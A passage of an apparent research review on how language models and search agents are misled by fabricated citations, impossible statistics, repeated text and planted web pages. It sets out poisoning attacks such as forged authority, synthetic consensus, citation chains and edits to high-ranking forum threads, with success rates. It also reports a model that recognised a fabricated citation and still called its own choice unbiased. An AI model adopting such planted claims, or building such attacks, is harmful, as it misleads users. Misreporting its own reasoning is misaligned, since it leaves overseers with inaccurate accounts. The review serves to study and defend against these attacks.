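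In the advertising version, the models rarely found the flaw even when they saw the claim alone, so they lacked the knowledge they needed. The infection version is the best evidence that the models failed to use what they knew. Five of the six identified the inflated correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews (GPT-5.4 did so in 20%), yet all six gave the analyst more influence with that correlation than with the valid one.

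The models that saw the claim alone were also told to look for statistical problems, so the comparison changes two things at once. Someone adding up four colleagues' estimates might miss an error they would catch as a reviewer. But the instruction doesn't fully explain the difference, because telling the models to verify the statistics in the thread lowered their trust in valid figures too.

Some models noticed the problem in the thread. Pradhan and Goley had another model read the reasoning that five of the six models wrote before answering, since GPT-5.4's wasn't available. In the venture capital version, the five questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those trials. In the other two versions, they raised doubts in at most 6.3% of trials and usually endorsed the analyst anyway. These rates are approximate because the model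 that read the reasoning agreed only moderately with a human reader about what counted as questioning.

In one infection trial, Opus 4.5 wrote that the correlation of 0.97 "could reflect overfitting", then cited the same figure as a reason to give the analyst the most weight. In a venture capital trial, Sonnet 4.5 called an interval suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49% and far from the consensus of about 82%.

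It can be reasonable for a model to endorse a source after questioning it. The interval might be a typing error, and an analyst with data on 2,400 accounts may still know more than a partner with a hunch. But it isn't reasonable for the model to identify a number as unreliable and then use that number as evidence of the source's rigour.

A model misled by fabricated citations may not correct itself when asked to check for bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had models choose between a correct answer in plain language and a wrong one with fabricated citations and academic jargon. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. The researchers then asked it whether the citations had biased its decision. It typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but concluded that its decision was unbiased because the answer was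 still relevant to the question. It corrected only 28 of its errors.

### What changes inside the model

A model could accept impossible statistics because it doesn't detect the flaw, or because it detects the flaw but doesn't act on it. Pradhan and Goley examined the internal activity of two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1, for evidence of either explanation.

They first used probes, which are simple tests of what information a model's activity contains. They found a direction for method by comparing the model's average activity for messages with a suitable method and for messages with an unsuitable one, much as Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise. If that direction also separates suitable from unsuitable methods in a different field, the model probably represents something general about method. They scored this separation from 0 to 1, where guessing would score 0.5.

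Probes for whether the method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for telling valid statistics from impossible ones in the four-source thread scored 0.52 and 0.56. So both models represented whether the method was suitable, but the probes found almost no general representation of whether the numbers were possible.

When the models received only the claims, the corresponding scores for statistics rose to 0.87 and 0.88. These scores overstate the improvement, because a direction learned from the venture capital or advertising version often pointed the wrong way in the infection version, and the researchers counted a reversed separation as a success. The models may therefore have represented three separate clues, such as too narrow an interval or too high a correlation, without any shared idea of an impossible number.

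A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test what influenced the answer, Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing on Qwen. They added random noise to the model's representation of the analyst's description, which changed its estimate. They then restored the original activity in one place at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned:

recovery = (restored estimate − disrupted estimate) ÷ (original estimate − disrupted estimate)

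Restoring the description's activity in the early stages of processing brought back much of the estimate, so the description influenced the answer. The pattern was almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. When two other sources agreed with the analyst, the description had much less effect, which suggests style matters most when a source is alone.

Qwen's written reasoning was switched off for this test, and the analysis covered only the first digit of its estimate. The analyst also influenced Qwen less than any other model. The tracing therefore can't explain why Sonnet would call an interval suspicious in its reasoning and then rely on the analyst. But in a separate comparison, four models showed the same neglect of impossible statistics with reasoning on and off.

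Pradhan and Goley suggest that the habit comes from training text, where published statistics are almost always consistent, so a model gains little by learning to check them. Later training improved OLMo 3's judgment of methods much more than its judgment of statistics. Between its first stage of instruction training and its last stage of reasoning training, the gap in the index between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

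Newer models also have trouble judging how strongly a genuine result supports a claim. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol biological hypotheses with up to 16 real experimental results each. The models could often tell which hypotheses were more likely to be true, but their stated probabilities scored no better overall than always answering 50%. They also tended to adjust these probabilities more than the results justified. In drug experiments, both models gave too much weight to summaries of activity across the genome, which were only indirectly relevant to the gene in question. The study did not test the effect of style, since all the results were genuine and had the same format, but it suggests that newer models still have trouble weighing a number by its relevance.

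### Citations on true and false claims

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested how language models respond to citations when they can't open the cited work. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each prompt pairs a true or false claim with a real or fabricated citation, and the four combinations are roughly equal in size. Each citation gives an author, a publication and a year. The researchers also recorded how each model responded to the claims without citations.

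The researchers tested three small models on the full set and four others on a balanced sample of about 15,000 prompts. They used another model to check each response for errors, either accepting a false claim or denying a true one. The table shows the results for true claims with fabricated citations, and whether fabricated citations made errors on false claims more or less common.

| Model | Errors on true claims with fabricated citations | Change from no citation, in percentage points | Errors on false claims |
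|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | No clear change |

Every model made more errors on true claims when those claims carried fabricated citations. Khurana and colleagues describe this as the worst combination for every model, but by their own figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims, even without citations (42.2% and 19.4%).

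Real citations, not only fabricated ones, increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points. In GPT-5.4 mini, a fabricated citation added 19.6 points and a real one 15.6, so most of the increase came from having a citation at all.

The details of the citation mattered less than its presence. Fabricated citations had about the same effect whether the journal was prestigious or obscure. Prestige tiers differed by at most 3.7 points, in no consistent order. In the three models that received the full set, error rates varied by only 0.7 to 1.9 points depending on the region an author's surname suggested. The citation's format and placement made more difference. Starting the prompt with "According to" and the source was usually among the riskiest formats, while giving only an author and year was usually the safest.

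A difference in method may explain why AuthorityBench found no prestige effect while Khan and colleagues found strong preferences between journals. The models in Khan's study chose between two versions of an abstract, so a journal's name could decide the choice. In AuthorityBench, a model judged one claim at a time and had no other journal to compare.

#### Why some models became more suspicious

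Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims for Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku, by 13.9 points for Llama and 6.5 for Claude. They also led these models to deny more true claims. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the citation may trigger closer scrutiny of the claim, but that alone would not explain the second result, because closer scrutiny should also have helped the models recognise true claims. A simpler explanation is that the citation made the models readier to reject any claim it accompanied, which would fit both results.

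Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on t, the share of cited claims that are true:

change in errors = t × increase on true claims − (1 − t) × decrease on false claims

If half the claims are true, Claude Haiku makes about 4 more errors per 100 claims (0.5 × 15.0 − 0.5 × 6.5). Its suspicion of cited claims would reduce errors overall only if fewer than about 30% of them were true. The share is presumably well above that on most of the web, because honest writers use citations too.

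Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models made more errors on both true and false claims, which suspicion can't explain. The citation may have distracted them, or made them trust some claims and distrust others.

The benchmark's construction could also have encouraged suspicion. In half the prompts, the citation came from a different field than the claim. Even the "real" citations for general knowledge claims were mismatched. Those claims came from Wikipedia and had no scholarly references, so the researchers used the authors, journals and years from scientific, medical and legal works. A true statement about an actor might therefore have carried the details of a cancer paper, which would give a reader good reason to doubt the citation but not the statement.

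Error rates were also highest on general knowledge claims. Llama and Claude Haiku both made errors about 77% of the time when true claims had fabricated citations. Legal claims were the least affected, and legal citations caused fewer errors on them than citations from other fields. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields.

The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. It received the correct answer and information about the citation, but couldn't look up whether the cited work existed or supported the claim. If a tested model replied that it couldn't confirm that the cited work supported a true claim, the judge might have counted this reasonable caution as a denial. The researchers report 90.7% agreement with human annotators on a sample of 1,500 responses, but the annotators also saw the correct answers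 and could have counted such replies the same way. The increase in errors may therefore include some justified doubts about citations as well as mistaken denials.

### When the same signal helps or harms a source

A scientific presentation made Pradhan and Goley's models trust an analyst more, while citations seem to have made several of Khurana and colleagues' models trust claims less. One difference is whether the models could have learned the facts in training. The company in the workplace thread was fictional, so its retention rate couldn't have appeared in any training text, and a description of 2,400 accounts was useful evidence. Many of the claims in AuthorityBench came from encyclopedia articles and exams. If a model has already learned that such a claim is true, a citation can add little to its confidence, but a strange citation can lower it.

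The signals also differed in content. The analyst explained how the estimate was produced, which would be good evidence if the explanation were honest. The citation gave only an author, a journal and a year, with no information about what the researchers did or found.

Fabricated citations can mislead a model even on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Yin and colleagues tested the effect of citations with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. When the wrong answer contained fabricated citations and jargon, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct one 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, about the same as guessing. In another test with questions from the same benchmark, the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant, and the three models scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8%. These higher scores suggest that the models could identify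 most of the correct answers, so the citations and jargon probably caused many of the errors in the first test. Yin and colleagues didn't report a score for plain versions of both answers, which would have measured the effect directly.

This result is closer to Pradhan and Goley's, although it involved known facts and citations. In both experiments, a well-presented source competed with plainer ones. A model that compares two answers may treat the one with references as better supported. A model that is given a single claim with a reference from the wrong field has no plainer answer to compare it with, and may detect the mismatch. None of these studies gave the same models the same claims in both formats, so this explanation remains untested.

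The effect of scientific style also depends on the speaker. In the experiment with meaningless statements in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, replacing New-Age vocabulary with physics terms raised the physicist's credibility only slightly, by at most 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, and in a few cases not at all. It lowered the spiritual leader's credibility by 0.40 to 4.60 points. Most of the change came from distrust of a speaker whose vocabulary did not fit their role.

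In medicine, a false statement may be most persuasive when it matches the document around it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers took real hospital discharge notes and added one fabricated recommendation to each. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the study tested 20 models and that the notes misled them more often than social media conversations did. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* gives acceptance rates of almost 47% for discharge notes and about 32% overall.

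The clinical style may not account for all of that gap. The social media material consisted of common health myths, which models have probably seen debunked many times, while the false advice in a discharge note was new and surrounded by accurate information. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to put the cold-milk advice into a Reddit post and a popular myth into a discharge note.

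## Attacks that forge authority and agreement

Fabricated citations and impossible statistics make a single document look more credible than it is. An attacker who controls several documents can also make them appear to agree, most easily by publishing the same claim twice.

### The same claim twice

Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of repetition using the same invented facts they had used to compare sources. When one table from a government agency conflicted with one from a social media user, the models overall preferred the agency's value. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the average source preference changed.

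| Support for the social media value | Average change in source preference | Value the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.90 points | Social media |
| Two users, named together above one copy | 6.17 points | Government |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.04 points | Social media |

A second copy with no new user moved the models by 30 points, while a second user with no new copy moved them by only 6. The second user should have had the larger effect, because only a new user could be an independent source of evidence.

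Most models also preferred a value that appeared twice without a source to one that appeared once with a source. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither value had a source, so naming a source still made some difference. Similarly, Schuster and colleagues note that psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more accurate after a single repetition, and that this can outweigh what they know about its source.

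The set-up made repetition more influential, since each model saw only three short tables and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

### Planting pages in real search results

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, published in June 2026, describes SearchGEO, a test that plants an attacker's pages among real search results. An honest user asks an ordinary question, and the attacker wants the agent to recommend an invented product or service. The attacker can publish web pages but can't alter the search engine, see the agent's instructions or use a real government, university or Wikipedia address. The test assumes that the attacker's pages appear whenever the agent searches for the topic.

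The 44 questions cover health, finance, law and consumer technology, with 11 in each. Topics include supplements for type 2 diabetes, password managers and tenants' rights. For each question, the researchers prepared a reference answer and checked it against authoritative sources, such as the American Diabetes Association's guidelines. The agent received up to ten saved Google results, in which the attacker's pages replaced either the top one or the top three. It could search again, and off-topic searches returned only genuine results.

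| Attack | What the attacker forges | Results replaced | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Text invisible to human readers that tells the agent what to recommend | 1 | 0.3% |
| Hidden claims | False evidence in the same invisible text | 1 | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A search extract that praises a product the page never mentions | 1 | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One source that looks institutional or expert | 1 | 14.2% |
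| Synthetic consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree without citing each other | 3 | 24.8% |
| Authority with a citation chain | An apparent authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% |

Each of the 13 models answered every question under these six conditions and once with no attack, giving 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacked. The attack success rate was the share of attacked cases in which the model adopted the attacker's claim. A recommendation counted even if the model added "consult your doctor". With no attack, no model recommended the invented product.

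Attacks that forge credibility worked far better than attacks that hide text. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded in 2.3% of cases (one question out of 44), while false evidence hidden in the same places succeeded in 18.2%. The researchers argue that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse suspicious commands. Forged evidence contains no command, so the model reaches the attacker's conclusion on its own.

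The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of attack or subject.

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
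| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Cheaper models were often easier to mislead than more expensive ones from the same company, as with Claude Haiku and Sonnet. The researchers worry that users who pick a cheaper model unknowingly get a less safe one. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than several small models from other companies, so price is a poor guide when comparing models from different companies.

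The most resistant models avoided the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and the researchers suggest that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Searching more doesn't guarantee resistance, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per question, more than any other model, and the attacks still succeeded 9.1% of the time. No attack succeeded against Sonnet in the 264 cases, but it may still be vulnerable. Even if the cases were fully independent, a model with a true attack success rate of about 1% could get the same result.

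For most models, the citation chain was the most effective attack. In an extreme case, Kimi K2.6 adopted the claim 2.3% of the time when three pages agreed and 29.5% of the time when they also cited an apparent authority. The researchers attribute this pattern to most models needing both authority and agreement before they recommend an unfamiliar product. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the exceptions, adopting the claim slightly more often when the pages agreed without citing each other. A citation chain should carry no more weight than its first link if the later pages merely repeat it, which a reader can check by following the links.

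The citation chain's success also varied by subject. It worked in 65.7% of consumer technology cases and 42.0% of legal cases, but in 23.1% of health cases and 18.2% of finance cases. The models' training data probably includes many warnings about miracle supplements and guaranteed returns, whereas a new password manager is not suspicious in itself.

The exact rates depend on how well the researchers forged their pages, which GPT-5.4 mini drafted and people edited. To test whether the choice of writer mattered, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample and ran the test again. At most one result in 308 changed. But the only model they tested this way was GPT-5.4 mini, which had adopted the claim only twice in the whole test, so the check is weak evidence of how Gemini would respond to better or worse forgeries. About 30% of the genuine results also lacked their full text because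 of paywalls and blocked downloads, which may have made the forged pages look more thorough.

### Distinct sources and copies

Synthetic consensus may have beaten forged authority simply because it used three pages instead of one. To examine this, the researchers varied the number of planted pages on Gemini 3 Flash. With one, two and three distinct pages, the consensus attack succeeded 39%, 55% and 77% of the time. The citation chain's success rate rose similarly. When the researchers planted one, two or three copies of the same institutional page, the success rate stayed roughly flat.

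The loss of three genuine results to the three planted pages does not seem to explain the rise, because the copies presumably pushed out as many and had no such effect. The position of the pages in the results made no significant difference. With three consensus pages, the attack succeeded 77.3% of the time when they were at the top of the list and 76.7% when they were at the bottom.

Gemini's lack of response to copies is rational, but it seems to contradict the finding by Schuster and colleagues that all 13 of their models favoured a repeated table. Several differences between the two tests could explain this. In Schuster's test, a second copy turned a tie into a two-to-one majority. In SearchGEO, the copies still had to compete with at least seven genuine results, and a duplicate web page is easy to recognise. Schuster also recorded any shift in the probability of an answer, while SearchGEO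 counted only outright recommendations and so could have missed a small effect of repetition. Schuster's models were older, all open-weight, and answered without reasoning. Nobody has run both tests on one model, so it is unclear whether newer models have stopped responding to copies or whether copies matter only when there is little else to read.

The findings agree that models give weight to separate pieces of text. Naming two users above one table had little effect in Schuster's experiment, but rewriting one claim as a news article, a forum thread and an institutional report had a large effect in SearchGEO, even though all three came from one attacker. A language model can produce such variations for a few cents, so an attacker has little reason to rely on exact copies.

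Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, placed 770 pages about invented brands among 72,039 real ones. They kept the number of planted pages constant and changed only how the pages supported the claim. In the simplest version, a personal or community post just asserted the claim. In the next, the claim appeared in a buying guide, ranking or review. In the most elaborate, ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback seemed to back it up. The researchers tested ten agents on 120 questions and counted only cases in which the agent had come across the brand.

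The agents became worse at recognising the false evidence as its apparent support grew. Agents that could search and open pages were less likely to recommend the fake brand than models that received all the text at once, but they were no better at identifying what was wrong with the evidence. An agent can avoid a fake brand only because it found a better-known one, which would not help in a market where every brand is obscure.

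### Shifts that the success rate misses

A model that declines to recommend a product may still describe it more favourably than it would have done without the attack. SearchGEO measures this with a score from 0 to 1. An answer that matches the reference gets 0, one that mentions the product neutrally gets 0.25, and one that offers it as a hedged option gets 0.5. At 0.75 the product is a main recommendation, and at 1 it has replaced the reference answer entirely. The effect of the attack is the difference between two runs:

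shift = score with the attack − score without it

The subtraction is needed because answers sometimes differed from the reference even without an attack, especially in health, where the reference answers were more cautious than current clinical guidance.

Successful attacks shifted the answer by 0.69 on average and failed ones by only 0.01, so most failed attacks had little effect. But the answer still moved by at least 0.3 toward the attacker's claim in 15.0% of failed citation-chain attacks, 9.6% of failed forged-authority attacks and 8.8% of failed synthetic-consensus attacks. Some of these shifts are probably chance differences between two runs of the same model. Attacks using hidden text and misleading snippets hardly ever succeeded, yet 2.5% to 2.7% of their failures showed a shift this large, which is a rough estimate of how often such shifts happen by chance.

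When these partial shifts are included, the citation chain affected about 47% of answers instead of 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a product, but it had eight such shifts in its 264 attacked cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 24.

Asking the model to check its own answer would not have reliably exposed the problem. On the consumer technology questions, GPT-5.4 mini served as an outside auditor and rated how credible each answer looked, without being told whether an attack had taken place. Answers that had adopted the attacker's claim received an average of 0.30 out of 1 from the auditor, compared with 0.61 from the models that had written them.

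### One bad page among five good ones

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm a single unreliable page can do. Their benchmark has 300 cases, divided equally among misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful output and planted instructions. In each case, they added one unreliable page to five genuine search results. They tested 15 models in up to three designs. In a fixed workflow, the program searched for the user's exact question and gave the model the results. With tool use, the model could run up to three searches of its own. In deep research, the agent split the question into parts and searched in several rounds. The unreliable page appeared only in the first search, so agents that searched again could find better evidence.

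| Model | Fixed workflow | Tool use | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the answer contained the harm the page was meant to cause. Further searching generally lowered them, though GPT-5-mini did worse in deep research than with simple tool use. Misinformation was the most effective of the five risks in every design, with an average success rate of 78.3% in the fixed workflow. GPT-5, which did as well as GPT-5-mini overall, still repeated the misinformation in 35.6% of cases in that workflow.

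These rates are much higher than SearchGEO's 14.2% for one forged authority, although most of the SafeSearch pages were not specially designed to look credible. The selection of cases explains part of the gap. Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the bad page had already misled Qwen3-8B, so the benchmark is good for comparing models but poor for estimating how often such pages succeed. The false events were also set after the models' training had ended, so the models could not check them against what they already knew. SearchGEO's agents had nine genuine results alongside the forged one, and Dong and colleagues found that the bad page did more damage when there were fewer genuine results. The models they tested, in September 2025, were also older than SearchGEO's.

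A user would have had trouble noticing the difference. Another model rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 100, and with tool use they averaged 91.6 when the results included the bad page and 90.7 when they didn't.

### Attackers who adapt

In these tests the attacker writes the pages once and never sees the result, but a real attacker can revise them. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to one document per question but lets them test it on a stand-in model before publishing. The document presents a false answer as a recent correction to what people used to believe, supposedly endorsed by several authorities. This targets a difficulty in retrieval-augmented generation. Developers supply documents partly because a model's knowledge goes out of date, so the model has to accept some corrections to what it learned.

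Four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, adopted the false answer in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. PoisonedRAG, an older attack, succeeded in 22% to 46% of cases when Lu and colleagues limited it to one document as well. Most of the effect came from the false history, since the first draft was nearly as effective as the revised versions. Increasing the number of named authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference, which is consistent with Schuster's finding that an extra name adds little without extra text.

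The collections that the models searched were unrealistically small. The one for the Natural Questions dataset had at most 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted documents. The results also varied between runs. Llama 3 8B adopted the false answer to 88% of the questions in this dataset in the main test, but to 71% in a later test with the same stated settings. That difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over its closest competitor on any set of questions, so the ranking of the attacks is uncertain.

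In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an attacker and a defender respond to each other over three rounds. The attacker was a language model with a pool of up to ten strategies. It compared the cases where a strategy worked with those where it failed, wrote new variants and kept the best. The defender was a search agent whose instructions described the attacker's known strategies. The researchers tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1, on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

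They counted two kinds of success. In the first, the agent accepted a forged document as evidence. In the second, which they call paralysis, the agent noticed a contradiction between forged and genuine documents, couldn't resolve it and refused to answer. The table shows their results averaged over the five models and three sets of questions. AuthChain is an earlier attack that uses a chain of evidence and forged authority, and doesn't adapt.

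| Attack | Defender's knowledge | Accepted forged evidence | Refused to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain | Not updated | 51% | 5% | 56% |
| AuthChain | Updated | 24% | 14% | 38% |
| Adaptive, round 1 | None | 27% | 48% | 75% |
| Adaptive, round 3 | Round 2 strategies | 16% | 49% | 65% |
| Adaptive, round 3 | Round 3 strategies | 17% | 48% | 65% |

The adaptive attacker remained effective when the defender knew its current strategies. It disrupted more answers than AuthChain but deceived the agents less often. Most of its extra successes were refusals, which counted as much as deception when the attacker chose which strategies to keep, so a test that rewarded only deception could have produced a different attacker. A refusal might satisfy someone who wants to bury an accurate report, but it doesn't help someone who wants to sell capsules.

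The averages combine models with very different results. On the HotpotQA question set, GLM-5.1 gave correct answers free of the attacker's influence 30% of the time in the first round. That rose to 82% when its instructions described the attacker's strategies. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 11% in both conditions.

The attacker also reinvented synthetic consensus without being given a template for it. In one early strategy, it only tried to confuse the agent with contradictory accounts. In a later version, it forged several documents that supported the same false fact, so that the fact seemed to come from many sources. In another case, once the defender could recognise an attack, the attacker kept most of the genuine data and altered a less noticeable detail. A defence designed to detect earlier forgeries may therefore miss new ones, even if the attacker has no special skill.

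### Whether the page is retrieved at all

Most of these tests put the attacker's page in front of the model, but on the open web it first has to get there. An attack's overall success is the product of two probabilities:

overall success = P(the page reaches the model) × P(the model adopts its claim, if it does)

SearchGEO and SafeSearch assume that the attacker's pages always appear in the search results. If synthetic consensus works 73% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash but the pages appear in only 5% of relevant searches, it will mislead users in fewer than 4% of those searches.

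When an attacker's pages are unlikely to appear in the results, most of the benefit of publishing several comes from having more chances for one to appear. Suppose each page has a 20% chance of appearing, independently of the others. Gemini's success rates are 39%, 55% and 77% when one, two and three pages appear, so publishing one page would succeed about 8% of the time and publishing three would succeed about 21% of the time. If agreement between pages added nothing and the rate stayed at 39% however many appeared, publishing three would still succeed about 19% of the time.

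Getting a planted document into the search results can be easy for anyone with permission to add to a closed collection. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) reports an experiment where ten coordinated documents took all ten places in the results from a collection of 100,000. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted questions, and never did so without the attack. The results contained no genuine documents, so this is mostly a failure of retrieval. The findings of Lu and colleagues also suggest that the attack depends mainly on retrieval. On MS MARCO, their largest collection, with about 9,100 genuine passages, a planted document reached the top five results for only 66% of questions. The four models adopted the false answer for 61% to 63% of questions, so the attack seems to have worked nearly every time the document reached the top five. *Overcoming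 the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), which concerns planted instructions instead of false evidence, likewise reports that a single text could consistently take control of a system once it had been retrieved.

Attacks on the open web are harder because an attacker can't simply add a page to Google's first ten results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this problem by altering pages that already rank well and that anyone can write on, such as Reddit threads. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents. User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of everything the agents retrieved, and the same few pages kept coming back however the question was worded. The researchers then simulated an attacker adding about 13 words to the most frequently retrieved of these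 pages, without changing the live pages.

The altered page turned up in 60.6% of runs with the agent Co-STORM, 76.2% with STORM and 57.4% with OmniThink. When Co-STORM found the page, its report mentioned the attacker's invented product or service about half the time, or in 30.7% of all runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker's main obstacle is getting the page retrieved, since the agents readily passed on what they found. The simulation favors the attacker in one respect, because it always included the added words in the search engine's short extract. A real search engine might quote a different part of the thread, and a moderator might delete the comment.

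The agents' exposure to manipulated pages depended heavily on the subject. Questions about cancelling a broadband contract kept leading to the same forum threads, but for questions about weight-loss supplements the agents found at most one recurring page that users could edit. The researchers suggest that health authorities' sites dominate those results. They then tested 460 questions from online communities devoted to supplements and other substances, most of which lack regulatory approval. For these questions, one altered page led the agent to recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

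Commercial agents may differ from one another as much as the open-source ones do. Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial agents, so they counted citations instead. For the 176 questions, 12.1% of the sources that Gemini Deep Research cited were pages written by users, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. These figures are a lower limit on exposure because an agent can also read pages it doesn't cite.

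Unreliable pages reach search agents even when nobody is targeting the agents. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 questions that different kinds of people might ask and collected 8,933 top Google results. GPT-4.1 judged 380 of them (4.3%) to be probable content farms, mainly because of shallow content, missing sources or heavy advertising. If such sites were spread evenly, about a third of searches would return at least one. The true share is likely lower because the sites probably cluster in certain subjects. These figures also depend on a language model's judgment, which could have missed content farms with convincing authors and references.

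The researchers put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to Qwen3-8B, with and without Google, to see whether ordinary search results change its answers. They chose obscure questions without settled answers because searches for these are more likely to return poor sites. Searching changed the answer in 46 cases. Most of these changes were toward accepting a risky treatment, often after the model read a personal blog.

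## What deployed assistants do with planted and disguised sources

SafeSearch and most of the other tests above assume that a planted page reaches the model. Several people have instead published pages on the live web about an invented disease, engineering method or hot-dog championship, then questioned commercial assistants about it. Others have counted how often assistants cite political sites that look like local newspapers. These tests record what a user would have received. But an outsider can't see which pages an assistant read and rejected, so the reasons for an answer are often uncertain.

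### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students where language models get their information. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she expected models to give weight to universities and named researchers, and to pick up words scattered across blogs, so she supplied all of these.

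Chris Stokel-Walker reported the case in *Nature* in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* draws on his report. Osmanovic Thunström's team put two posts on Medium, the blogging platform, and two papers on a preprint server, which publishes research without peer review. She designed the lead author to fail a quick check, unlike the personas that content farm operators build. His name was "Lazljiv Izgubljenovic", which translates roughly as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. One paper stated that it was entirely made up, as were its 50 participants. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funder was the "Sideshow Bob Foundation".

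In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, and others followed questions about blue light and discoloured eyelids.

Chatbots gave more sensible answers when a user described only the symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the condition she had invented, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Red eyelids have many well-documented causes, so the chatbots had plenty of other diagnoses to suggest until the question narrowed to blue light.

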